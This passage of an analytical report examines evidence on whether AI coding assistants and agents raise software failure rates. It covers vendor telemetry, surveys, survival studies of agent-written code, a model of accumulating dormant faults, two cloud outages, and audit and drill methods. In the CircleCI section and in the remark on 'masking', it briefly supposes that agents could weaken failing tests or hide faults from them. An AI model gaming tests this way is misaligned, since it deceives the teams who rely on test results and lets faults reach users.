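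The ratio also differs from the change failure rate, which is a share of deployments. Only about 10% of the dataset includes deployment data. In that part, deployments per week fell by about 11% and lead time from commit to production rose by 480%, but teams varied so much that Faros advises caution. If these teams also merged 16% more pull requests, each 51% larger, their average deployment carried about twice as much code. Larger batches would then explain part of any rise in their change failure rate.

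The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is the more useful result for operational risk because it comes closest to failure intensity. However, Faros has only a before-and-after comparison, with no group of teams that went without AI over the same period. The quarters with the most AI use are usually the latest ones, so the increase includes the effects of anything else that changed over the two years, such as growth in customers or better recording of incidents.

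Readers often misattribute the 242.7% figure to DORA. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* is a likely source of the confusion, because it presents the company's telemetry beside DORA's survey results under a title that mentions only DORA. People also cite the figures of 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests as DORA findings, though both come from Faros' 2025 study.

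That article describes the rise in bugs per developer, which was 9% in the 2025 study and 54% in the 2026 one, as "accelerating". But the two studies cover different companies, and Faros warns in the 2026 report against reading precise trends into the comparison.

### Do good engineering practices protect a team?

Faros presents its report as a challenge to DORA, which expects strong teams to cope better with AI. Faros found the same deterioration at organisations with mature practices and good delivery metrics. It argues that surveys miss this because they record how developers feel, and developers feel productive long before they notice the incidents. Faros sells telemetry, so this argument favours its own product.

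The two findings may conflict less than Faros suggests, because Faros reports percentage changes. In Alenezi's simulation, adopting both AI-generated code and agents raised the strong team's failures by 171% and the weak team's by 109%. However, the strong team had only about 0.5 more failures a week, compared with 0.9 more for the weak team. Good practices therefore protected the strong team's users, but a study of percentage changes would not show this.

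To settle the question, Faros would have to publish the number of incidents at mature and less mature organisations before and after they adopted AI, and DORA would have to follow the same teams over time.

### Change failure rates at DX's customers

DX, which also sells engineering analytics, does report the change failure rate. *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, by DX's deputy CTO, Reock, covers more than 500 organisations that use the company's platform. The data cover April to June 2026, with some going back to the third quarter of 2025.

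Reock found no uniform rise in the change failure rate, which he calls the most unpredictable metric in the report. In the previous edition, some companies' rates had risen by nearly 2 percentage points. In this one, the outliers' rates had moved by about 3 points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. For a company starting at 4%, a 3-point rise would nearly double the number of failures per deployment, and a 3-point fall would cut it by three quarters. Changes this large occurred at "many organizations" according to the report's summary, but at outliers according to its chapter on quality.

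Some changes of this size happen by chance. If 500 companies each made 200 deployments a quarter with a constant true change failure rate of 4%, about 80 of them would still see their measured rate move by 3 percentage points or more from one quarter to the next. If each made 1,000 deployments, on average fewer than one would. Deployment frequency rose in most parts of DX's sample, which should have made the rates steadier. If the rates still became more volatile, something probably did change at those companies.

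It is less clear that AI was the cause. Reock says the volatility existed before AI and that AI has amplified it. But DX has stopped comparing companies with and without AI because, he says, more than 90% of developers in the industry now use it, which leaves no control group. His evidence for amplification is therefore that the swings widened during a year in which AI use increased. Over three quarters, the share of code written by AI at DX's customers rose from 24% to 52%.

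Recovery times also worsened, with more failed deployments taking a long time to fix. Reock hypothesizes that failures in AI-written code may be harder to trace when the developer who merged it didn't fully understand it. But developers at the same companies said debugging in production had become slightly easier. Both could be true if AI helps with common faults and the remaining ones take longer.

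In DX's surveys, developers rated their code as 3.8% easier to understand and modify than a year earlier, but their confidence that a change wouldn't break something fell by 6.1%. Pull requests nearly doubled in size over the same period, and a large change can be readable and still have unforeseen effects.

### CircleCI's builds got worse, then better

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies, so its data covers an earlier stage of the pipeline. Its *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analyses more than 28 million workflows, or automated runs, from September 2025. On the main branch, the shared copy of the code that teams release from, 70.8% of runs succeeded. This was the lowest share in over five years and below CircleCI's recommended 90%.

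The typical time to repair a failed build rose by 13% to 72 minutes across all branches, but it fell slightly to 59 minutes on the main branch, which is closest to production. The report's summary mentions only that teams take longer to fix failures.

CircleCI blames AI-assisted code for the extra failures. But its workflow data doesn't identify which code AI wrote, so it shows only that builds failed more often while AI use was growing. CircleCI also recommends "autonomous validation" as the solution and sells a product for it.

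The success rate on the main branch then rose to 76.7% in CircleCI's second-quarter update, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter, reports that by August 2026 success rates had recovered from their low and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. The August data covers more than 22 million workflows.

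This recovery happened while agents were taking on much more work. Rojas reports that their share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September. GitHub and CircleCI have different customers, but the improvement at CircleCI suggests that using more agents does not necessarily lead to more broken builds. Better models may have helped, and teams may have learned to use them in smaller steps.

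None of this shows what happened in production. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a fault. If the tests catch 15 of them, 85% of builds succeed and five faulty changes are released. If better tests catch 18, the success rate falls to 82% even though only two faulty changes are released. Conversely, if agents had learned to weaken failing tests, the success rate would rise while more faults got through. CircleCI's data doesn't show whether a higher rate comes from weakened tests or better code.

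CircleCI claims that the top 5% of teams have learned to use AI to release more software. In September 2025, activity on their main branches was 26% higher than a year earlier, while the median team's had fallen by 7%. The blog post *More code, less delivery* points out that the top teams' average pipeline took six seconds, which is too short to compile and test most software. Some of these teams may be running trivial automated jobs. The median figure doesn't have this problem and suggests that much of the extra code written in 2025 was not reaching production.

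### One team and one company

The clearest favourable result comes from Gunawan and colleagues, who studied a single team whose change failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. Their study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that they compared periods with and without the AI tools but did not assign the periods at random.

With only 42 changes, one deployment could account for the improvement. For example, three failures in 21 deployments is a rate of 14.3%, and two in 23 is 8.7%. By the standard sample-size formula, the team would need about 500 deployments in each period to detect such a difference reliably. At its later pace of 3.4 deployments a week, the second period alone would take almost three years.

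Gunawan's study still matters because it concerns AI in the pipeline, whereas most of the larger datasets mainly reflect AI that writes code. Agentic action had a similar effect on the weak team in Alenezi's simulation. The failure rate there fell mostly because batches got smaller, while the number of failures barely changed, as it did for Gunawan's team. One team is too few to generalise from, but its figures are what Alenezi's model would predict.

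InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify merged more than twice as many changes a month with AI-assisted development. The increase prompted the company to review its quality and reliability controls. It changed its testing, monitoring, rollback capacity and workload priorities, and automated more maintenance.

Spotify's account is evidence about the volume of changes. If a company merges twice as many changes, the number of failures stays constant only if each change is half as likely to fail. Larger rollback capacity limits how long each failure lasts but doesn't make failure less likely. Spotify evidently did not expect its existing controls to handle the new volume alone, which DORA's amplifier theory would predict even at a company with strong engineering.

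### Asking managers whether AI caused an outage

Some surveys ask managers directly about failures instead of using delivery metrics. In two surveys published in 2026, one by New Relic and one by Undo with the research firm Coleman Parkes, managers said that AI-written code had caused outages. New Relic sells monitoring software and Undo sells debugging tools, both of which help when software fails.

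Such answers record what managers believe, and a manager often has no way to know whether AI was involved in a failure. Even Amazon, with full access to its own records, got into a public argument about which of its outages involved AI. A manager who has just read about that argument may be quicker to suspect AI the next time something breaks.

Accurate answers wouldn't show that AI makes outages more common either. Suppose AI writes half of a company's changes, and those changes are as safe as the ones people write. If faulty changes cause five outages a year, there is a 97% chance that AI wrote at least one of those changes. Nearly every manager at companies like this could truthfully say that AI-written code had caused an outage, even though there would have been just as many outages without AI. It would be more useful to ask whether the total number of outages has gone up, and by how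 much.

People can also judge AI too favourably. In DORA's 2025 survey, 59% of respondents said AI had improved their code quality, according to TechTarget, but the same survey found that heavier AI use was associated with less stable releases. Both findings can be true if developers write better code with AI but their teams' releases fail more often because everyone is merging more code.

### Comparing the results

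| Source | Data | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2024 | About 3,000 survey responses | Stability 7.2% lower for every 25% more AI adoption | Respondents' estimates of delivery performance |
| DORA, 2025 | Nearly 5,000 survey responses, June–July 2025 | Throughput higher with AI, stability still lower | The same, on a new scale |
| Faros | 22,000 developers, two years to March 2026 | Monthly incidents +57.9%, incidents per pull request +242.7% | Recorded incidents |
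| Reock | More than 500 organisations, April–June 2026 | Change failure rate up or down by as much as 3 points, longer recoveries | Failed deployments |
| CircleCI | 28 million workflows in September 2025, 22 million in August 2026 | Success on the main branch at 70.8%, then recovering | Failed builds |
| Gunawan and colleagues | One team, 42 changes | Change failure rate from 14.3% to 8.7% | Failed deployments |

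The differences in the last column account for part of the disagreement. A faulty change that fails its tests worsens only CircleCI's numbers, while one that passes its tests and takes down a service worsens everyone's numbers except CircleCI's. CircleCI could therefore correctly report an improvement in the same month that Faros correctly reported more incidents among its customers.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. DORA's respondents answered in the early months of coding agents, and CircleCI's low point came about two months later. Faros' data ends in March 2026. Only CircleCI has figures from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear from these sources whether production recovered along with the builds. DX's spring data shows little sign of a recovery in production.

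The sources contradict each other on how often teams release. Faros found about 11% fewer deployments per week at high levels of AI adoption, while DX found double-digit increases across most of its sample. Faros has this metric for only a tenth of its dataset, so DX's result is probably the better guide. Release frequency matters because the change failure rate would rise with fewer, larger deployments and should fall with more frequent ones.

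Some results recur across methods. Developers produce more changes with AI. DX measured a 37% rise in complexity-weighted pull requests over a year, and Spotify's merged changes more than doubled. Changes are also larger, by about half in Faros's data and by nearly 100% in DX's. Both companies found that reviews had slowed down or become a source of frustration, and Faros found that 31% more pull requests were merged without review. More changes, larger changes and less review would produce more failures even if AI wrote code as well as people do.

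Lower stability also appears in both DORA surveys and in Faros' telemetry. Surveys and incident records have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it likely that failures really did rise between 2024 and early 2026, at least among heavy users of AI. The size of the rise is unknown because DORA's scores can't be converted into failures, Faros' headline ratio overstates the increase, and DX reports swings in both directions without an average. A team that wants a figure for planning would do better to use its own records than any of these percentages.

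These studies also contain little data on agents that work unattended. Faros found that agents had opened fewer than 1% of pull requests in its data, at a time when GitHub was reporting 17%. The figures differ partly because Faros counts only cases in which an agent writes and submits a change without a person starting the process, while GitHub counts pull requests that began with an agent's draft. Agents such as Claude Code and Cursor wrote much of the code in Faros' data, but a developer was usually directing them.

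Faros predicts that the pressure on every one of its metrics would be "an order of magnitude greater" if companies removed the developer who supervises the agent. Its data can't support that estimate because it includes almost no unattended agents. Unattended agents could do worse because nobody catches their mistakes, or better because companies give them only routine work.

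## Latent risk behind rising throughput

Surveys and incident records cover only failures that have already happened. A fault can sit in production for months before anything triggers it, and until then it affects none of the five delivery metrics. If agents add such faults faster than people find them, a team's metrics can look good while its system becomes riskier.

Latent risk is danger that is already in a system but hasn't yet caused a failure. It consists of dormant faults and any loss in the team's ability to understand and repair the system. Each makes the other more harmful, because a dormant fault does more damage if nobody can fix it quickly once it surfaces.

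### A falling rework rate with a growing stock

Suppose a team makes 100 deployments a month, and these bring 20 new dormant faults into production. Each month, 3% of the faults in the stock surface, and each one leads to an unplanned repair deployment. Another 5% disappear without anyone noticing them, for example because a developer rewrites the faulty code for some other reason. The stock therefore changes as follows:

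next month's stock = 92% of this month's stock + new faults

The stock is steady at 250 faults, where 8% of it equals the number of new faults. Of these 250, 7.5 surface in an average month, so the deployment rework rate is 7.5%.

The team then adopts agents. Deployments double to 200 a month, and dormant faults per deployment rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The team now adds 60 dormant faults a month instead of 20.

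| Time since adoption | Dormant faults | Repairs per month | Rework rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 250 | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| First month | 250 | 7.5 | 3.8% |
| 3 months | 361 | 10.8 | 5.4% |
| 6 months | 447 | 13.4 | 6.7% |
| 9 months | 514 | 15.4 | 7.7% |
| 12 months | 566 | 17.0 | 8.5% |
| 24 months | 682 | 20.5 | 10.2% |
| Long run | 750 | 22.5 | 11.3% |

The rework rate halves in the first month because deployments double while the existing dormant faults cause the same number of repairs. After three months, the rate is still only 5.4%, although the number of dormant faults has grown by 44%. The rate returns to its old level after about nine months, when the system contains twice as many dormant faults as before, and eventually settles near 11%.

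The early figures contain almost no information about the quality of the agents' code. The team would expect 24 repairs in the first three months if the agents had kept faults per deployment at 0.2, and 26 if the rate were 0.3. Chance moves such a count by about five in either direction. Even if the agents' code were as good as the team's, the stock of faults would still double to 500, because twice as many deployments introduce twice as many faults.

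Deploying less often can make the problem visible. If the team went back to 100 deployments after a year, its rework rate would double from 8.5% to 17%, because it would still make 17 repairs in half as many deployments. A manager might blame the slowdown for the increase, even though the faults had been accumulating all year.

### What the dip depends on

The numbers in this model are invented, and some teams would see no dip in the rework rate. The dip here comes entirely from the extra deployments. If the team had stayed at 100 deployments a month while faults per deployment rose by half, the rate would have climbed from the start, reaching 8.3% after three months.

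The length of the dip depends on how quickly faults leave the stock. If faults surfaced and disappeared four times as fast, the rework rate would return to its old level in about two months. A busy consumer website, where people use every feature each day, may be closer to this case than an accounting system with a routine that runs once a year.

Agents rewrite a lot of code, so they could also remove a larger share of latent faults before anyone notices them. If that share doubled to 10% a month, the stock would level off at about 460 faults and the rework rate at 6.9%. The rework rate would then stay permanently below its old level, although the team would be making almost twice as many repairs a month as before.

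The model also leaves out faults that cause failures immediately, which make up 30% of the defects that reach production in Alenezi's simulation. If the team in the model had the same mix and fixed each immediate failure with a hotfix, its rework rate would rise from 16.1% to 16.6% in the first month instead of halving. Its change failure rate would also rise, from about 9% to 13%. The false reassurance therefore arises mainly when agents add latent faults without adding as many immediate ones. Better tests could cause this by catching the obvious mistakes. Masking could too, since a fault that an agent hides from a test may also be hard to notice in production.

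The least realistic assumption is that every dormant fault has the same 3% chance of surfacing each month. In practice, faults that are easy to trigger surface first, and those that remain need an unusual combination of events. Two large outages began when such a combination triggered a dormant fault.

### A July fix and a November outage

In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect people to its email service, Exchange Online, and many other Microsoft 365 services. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread gradually over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months "without impact".

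The fix had a fault that caused lock contention, in which many processes hold each other up while waiting for the same resource. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this could use up a server's processor and memory, and that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

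On 12 November, part of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved onto the gateway, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says this combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the fault. In its preliminary report, the company had attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report gives planned maintenance as the cause.

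A fault that appears only when two ordinary conditions coincide can stay dormant for months. Suppose maintenance reduces capacity on one day in 20 and, independently, Teams traffic moves to the gateway on one day in 20. Both happen on the same day about once in 400 days, so the fault has a 74% chance of staying dormant for four months. If a system contains 40 such faults, each triggered by its own equally rare combination, one will surface about every ten days.

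Once servers began to lock up, Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to the healthy servers, which then locked up too. More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding within two hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the times from the final report, including the disruption's total length of 23 hours and 50 minutes.

Engineers could not quickly undo a change that was several months old with rollback or feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off), so they had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so engineers brought them back in batches.

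The delivery metrics would have shown almost none of this. The July deployment needed no immediate intervention, so it was a success under DORA's definition. No deployment failed on 12 November. The emergency update would count towards the deployment rework rate, but only as much as a correction to a single page.

Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft said this on 13 November, when it was still blaming a network capacity upgrade. Two days later, its preliminary report named the July fix. Neither account gives any reason to think that an agent wrote the fault.

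### A blank field at Google Cloud

Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, which checks that each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the new code region by region, but the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

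Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code had no error handling for the missing values, so it crashed. Each copy of the program then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Gradual release did not help in either outage, because the conditions that triggered each fault did not occur during the code rollout. At Google, the trigger was a change to policy data, which spread everywhere at once.

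As with the deletion at DataTalks.Club, the change failure rate would include this failure only if the team logs such changes as deployments. Even then, the failure would count against the policy change of 12 June rather than the faulty code of 29 May.

Google and Microsoft each had a dormant fault that spread across the world, but Google recovered much faster. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and the new feature already had an emergency switch to turn it off. They had used the switch everywhere within 40 minutes, although the largest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because restarting programs overloaded a database. Microsoft had to build a way to disable the faulty code during its outage. The ability to repair a system can therefore matter as much as the number of faults in it.

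These two outages show how dormant faults can cause large failures. Neither is evidence against coding agents, and Google's report doesn't mention AI. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) accepts that nobody has traced an outage to AI-written code but still sees the November failures as a warning. He argues that if careful teams using their usual process can leave such a fault in place for months, teams that merge more code than they can read will leave more such faults.

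Woodruff bases his reasoning on the time available for review. If eight developers each spend a fifth of their week reviewing code and each begins to produce three times as much, thorough review would take three fifths of everyone's week. He expects most teams to approve changes without really reading them instead. That makes a larger stock of latent faults plausible, but its size also depends on how many faults the agents' code contains. Several researchers have tried to measure that number by tracking code after it is merged into a project.

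### How often people have to repair agents' code

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They chose projects to which agents had contributed for at least three months and identified agents' commits by author names and signatures. For every added line, they looked for the first later commit that changed or removed it and classified that commit by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

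The study used a hazard ratio to compare how fast the remaining lines written by agents and by people in the same repository changed at any given time. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For all types of change combined, the ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so agents' code survived about as long as people's.

The ratio was 1.49 for corrective changes, which fix bugs or security problems or undo earlier work. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.05 to 2.12, so the true rate for agents' lines could be only slightly higher than for people's or more than twice as high.

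A ratio of 1.49 is close to the 50% increase in faults per deployment that the stock model assumed. But the model's figure is for faults that stay dormant, while Xia and Miller counted faults that someone had found. The gap between agents' and people's code opened soon after merging, and the two curves then ran roughly parallel, which suggests that many of the extra faults were found early. This evidence is weak because a statistical check could not distinguish the early effect from the later one, and the study is too short to follow most code for a full year.

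Security scans can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, so they come closer to counting dormant faults. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per line of source code as people's commits, and 1.51 times as many severe warnings. Agents also added slightly more outside packages (dependencies) with known vulnerabilities. The scans detect only the patterns they have rules for, and some warnings are false alarms.

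Xia and Miller also found that the more of a project's code came from agents, the more repairs the project needed the following month. When the agents' share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was corrective were about 8% higher. The same held for commits made by people, so the additional repairs were not only agents fixing their own code.

Lack of review was the project characteristic most clearly related to how soon agents' code changed. Each 10-point increase in the share of unreviewed pull requests was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher for agents' code. That ratio covers all changes, not just repairs, and the six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing has a similar effect, but they estimated a higher ratio for projects in which tests made up more of the changed files. That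 estimate was not statistically significant.

### Reverts differ more between agents than between agents and people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined a more drastic repair, the revert, which undoes an earlier change. The study followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and searched for commits whose messages indicated a revert. Reverts followed 6.1% of pull requests from Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

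These figures are a reason not to treat agents' code as a single category. If a company switched from one agent to another, its number of reverts could change more than it did when the company first adopted agents. The figures are less reliable for ranking the agents, because of how the study was designed.

Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests. Those repositories contained 9,750 agent pull requests, but the revert rate for Codex covers 17,756, so at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests must have come from other repositories. People there may have given Codex easier work or reverted changes less often. The search for reverts also examined only commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. It could count a revert of some other change to that file against the wrong pull request, and it would miss a rewrite that did not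 mention a revert.

A low revert rate is also poor evidence that code has no dormant faults, because people revert changes when they notice a problem. Kraishan searched the added code for risky patterns, such as passwords written into a program, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller found the opposite when they scanned code. The two studies used different tools, and Kraishan counted affected pull requests while Xia and Miller counted warnings per line. The studies also covered different agents, since Codex dominated Kraishan's sample and Claude Code contributed very little to it.

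### Eighty-eight ways to measure survival

Disagreements like this led Rahman and colleagues to test how far the choice of method determines the result. They took 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset and ran 88 different analyses of how long the lines survived. The analyses differed, for example, in whether they counted lines or whole pull requests, whether they treated a renamed variable as a change, and whether they compared code across all repositories or only within each one.

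For Devin, the result depended on these choices. Across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code if every line counted as independent evidence. That assumption is unrealistic, because one commit often changes hundreds of lines in the same project. With a correction for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when the labels were shuffled at random. Comparisons within repositories showed no difference.

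Results were steadier for code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot. This code tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method affected the size of the difference much more than its direction.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five earlier studies to their own data. Using Xia and Miller's design, they too found no significant difference in survival within repositories. But the result on corrective maintenance depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Language models scored around 0.7, about the same as two people judging the same commits. Xia and Miller used rules together with a language model for unclear cases, and their classifier agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 commits. Their finding on corrective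 maintenance still needs confirmation from other data, but this agreement suggests that it is not due to crude keyword rules alone.

Code survival would be a poor measure of latent risk even if every method produced the same result. A dormant fault survives because nobody has noticed it. Code can also last for years because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because everyone is afraid to change it. The 49% difference in corrective changes is more informative, although closer scrutiny of agents' code could account for part of it.

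The age of the agents limits all three studies. The pull requests in Kraishan's study date from December 2024 to July 2025, and AIDev covers the same early generation. Xia and Miller's data runs to May 2026, so it is the best of the three for judging current practice, but it averages results across a year in which the models changed several times. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes per line, but they also produce much more code. In the stock model, doubling the number of deployments added as many dormant faults as the drop in quality did.

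On balance, the evidence supports a modest increase in repairs per line for code from the agents of 2025 and early 2026, though the size of the increase varies widely between projects and possibly between agents. None of the studies measures how many faults are still dormant. A team planning for a growing number of dormant faults should therefore base its estimate mainly on how much more code it releases.

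### Losing the ability to repair

A larger stock of latent faults does more damage if each repair also takes longer. In the stock model, 7.5 faults surface each month before agents arrive. If each takes two hours to repair, users face 15 hours of trouble a month. In the long run after agents arrive, 22.5 faults surface each month, and if each then takes three hours to repair, users face 67.5 hours. That is 4.5 times as many hours of trouble from three times as many faults.

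Little direct evidence shows whether AI makes systems harder to repair. In a study of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, cited by Xia and Miller, He and colleagues found that development sped up only temporarily, while code complexity and the number of static-analysis warnings rose persistently. More complex code is usually harder to repair, but complexity scores are only an indirect measure of how long an engineer needs to repair it during an outage.

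The main counterevidence is *Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled trial by Borg and colleagues, which found that AI assistants did little harm to the maintainability of code. Its design avoids the problem of task selection. However, it studied assistants rather than autonomous agents, and a developer who works with an assistant is likely to know the resulting code better than one who approves an agent's pull request after a glance.

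In Xia and Miller's records, agents made nearly half of the later changes to agents' code, even though people made far more commits overall. This pattern hints at how a team could lose its knowledge of the code. It is efficient while it works, but if agents both write and maintain a part of the system, people may first read that code during an outage, after an agent has failed to fix it. The team's delivery metrics would show nothing unusual until then.

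### Finding dormant faults before they fail

A team doesn't have to wait for faults to surface. It can estimate how many it is missing by planting some itself. Before review, someone adds known faults to a sample of changes, modelled on past mistakes such as the online shop's blank postcode, and removes any that remain before release. The share that reviewers and tests find is an estimate of how many real faults they find:

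estimated real faults = real faults found ÷ share of planted faults found

If the team finds 12 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, it can estimate that there were 50 real faults and that 20 escaped. With only 20 planted faults the estimate is rough, and anything from about 7 to 53 escaped faults would be consistent with the result. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. The method is most useful for tracking changes over time. If the share of planted faults that the team finds drops from 60% to 45% after it adopts agents, the share of faults that escape review has risen by about 38%, from 40% to 55%. The team can learn this before any of the escaped faults surface.

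Audits look for faults in released changes. The team draws a random sample of these changes and has someone who neither wrote nor reviewed them examine each one thoroughly. Suppose 20% of deployments contained a dormant fault before the team used agents and 30% do now. By the usual sample-size formula, auditors who find every fault need about 290 deployments from each period to detect the difference reliably. The team in the stock model makes that many deployments in six weeks, whereas its rework rate takes nine months just to return to its old level.

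The obstacle is time. At an hour per deployment, the two samples would take 580 hours, or more than three months of one person's work. Auditors who find only half of the faults would need about 680 deployments from each period. A team with less time could examine unreviewed changes more often than reviewed ones, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate. Automated scans take far less time and can cover the whole system. Liu and colleagues used such tools to study whether the issues that agents introduce persist in a project. A team could also track how many warnings are still open and how old they are. After the June outage, Google promised to improve its own static analysis to catch missing error handling of the kind that crashed Service Control.

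Recovery drills test whether the team can still repair what it has built. In a simple drill suggested by Microsoft's outage, engineers choose a change that went live three months ago and time how long they take to disable it in a copy of the system. If they first have to write new code, as Microsoft's engineers did, the team discovers the problem without an outage. The drill should include restarting servers under full load, because returning traffic slowed the recovery at both companies.

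Teams that rely on agents for repairs should run some drills without them, because an agent that depends on the failed system, or on the same cloud provider, could be unavailable during an outage. Google's public status page went down in the outage it was supposed to report on, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. Comparing recovery times with and without the agent also shows how much the team still understands about the system.

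Teams can use drills to find new faults as well as to practise responding to known ones. Each condition behind Microsoft's outage was routine, so engineers could have reproduced them together on the newest hardware. At Google, a test policy with blank fields would have crashed the new code before any customer depended on it. But a large system has too many combinations of conditions to test them all, so a team has to choose to test those that would do the most harm.

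The team can also make the delivery data less misleading by recording the age of the change behind each failure. It can then group deployments by the month they went live and compare the groups at the same age. In the stock model, 1.7 of every 100 deployments made before the agents were introduced lead to a failure within three months, compared with 2.5 of every 100 made afterwards. The dip disappears because each repair counts against the month the fault was introduced, not the month it was fixed.

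This comparison gives the right direction but is slow. Even with a well-established old rate, the team would need about 2,150 new deployments to detect the difference reliably. At 200 a month, that takes almost 11 months, plus three months for the last group to reach the same age. The comparison also depends on tracing each failure to the right change, and old faults are the hardest to trace.

Age records can also show, with less data, how many of a team's failures come from old changes. If many do, the team's usual remedy, rolling back the latest deployment, will often not work. In the stock model, 78% of the faults that surface in a normal month are more than three months old. The share is probably smaller in real systems, because many faults surface early.
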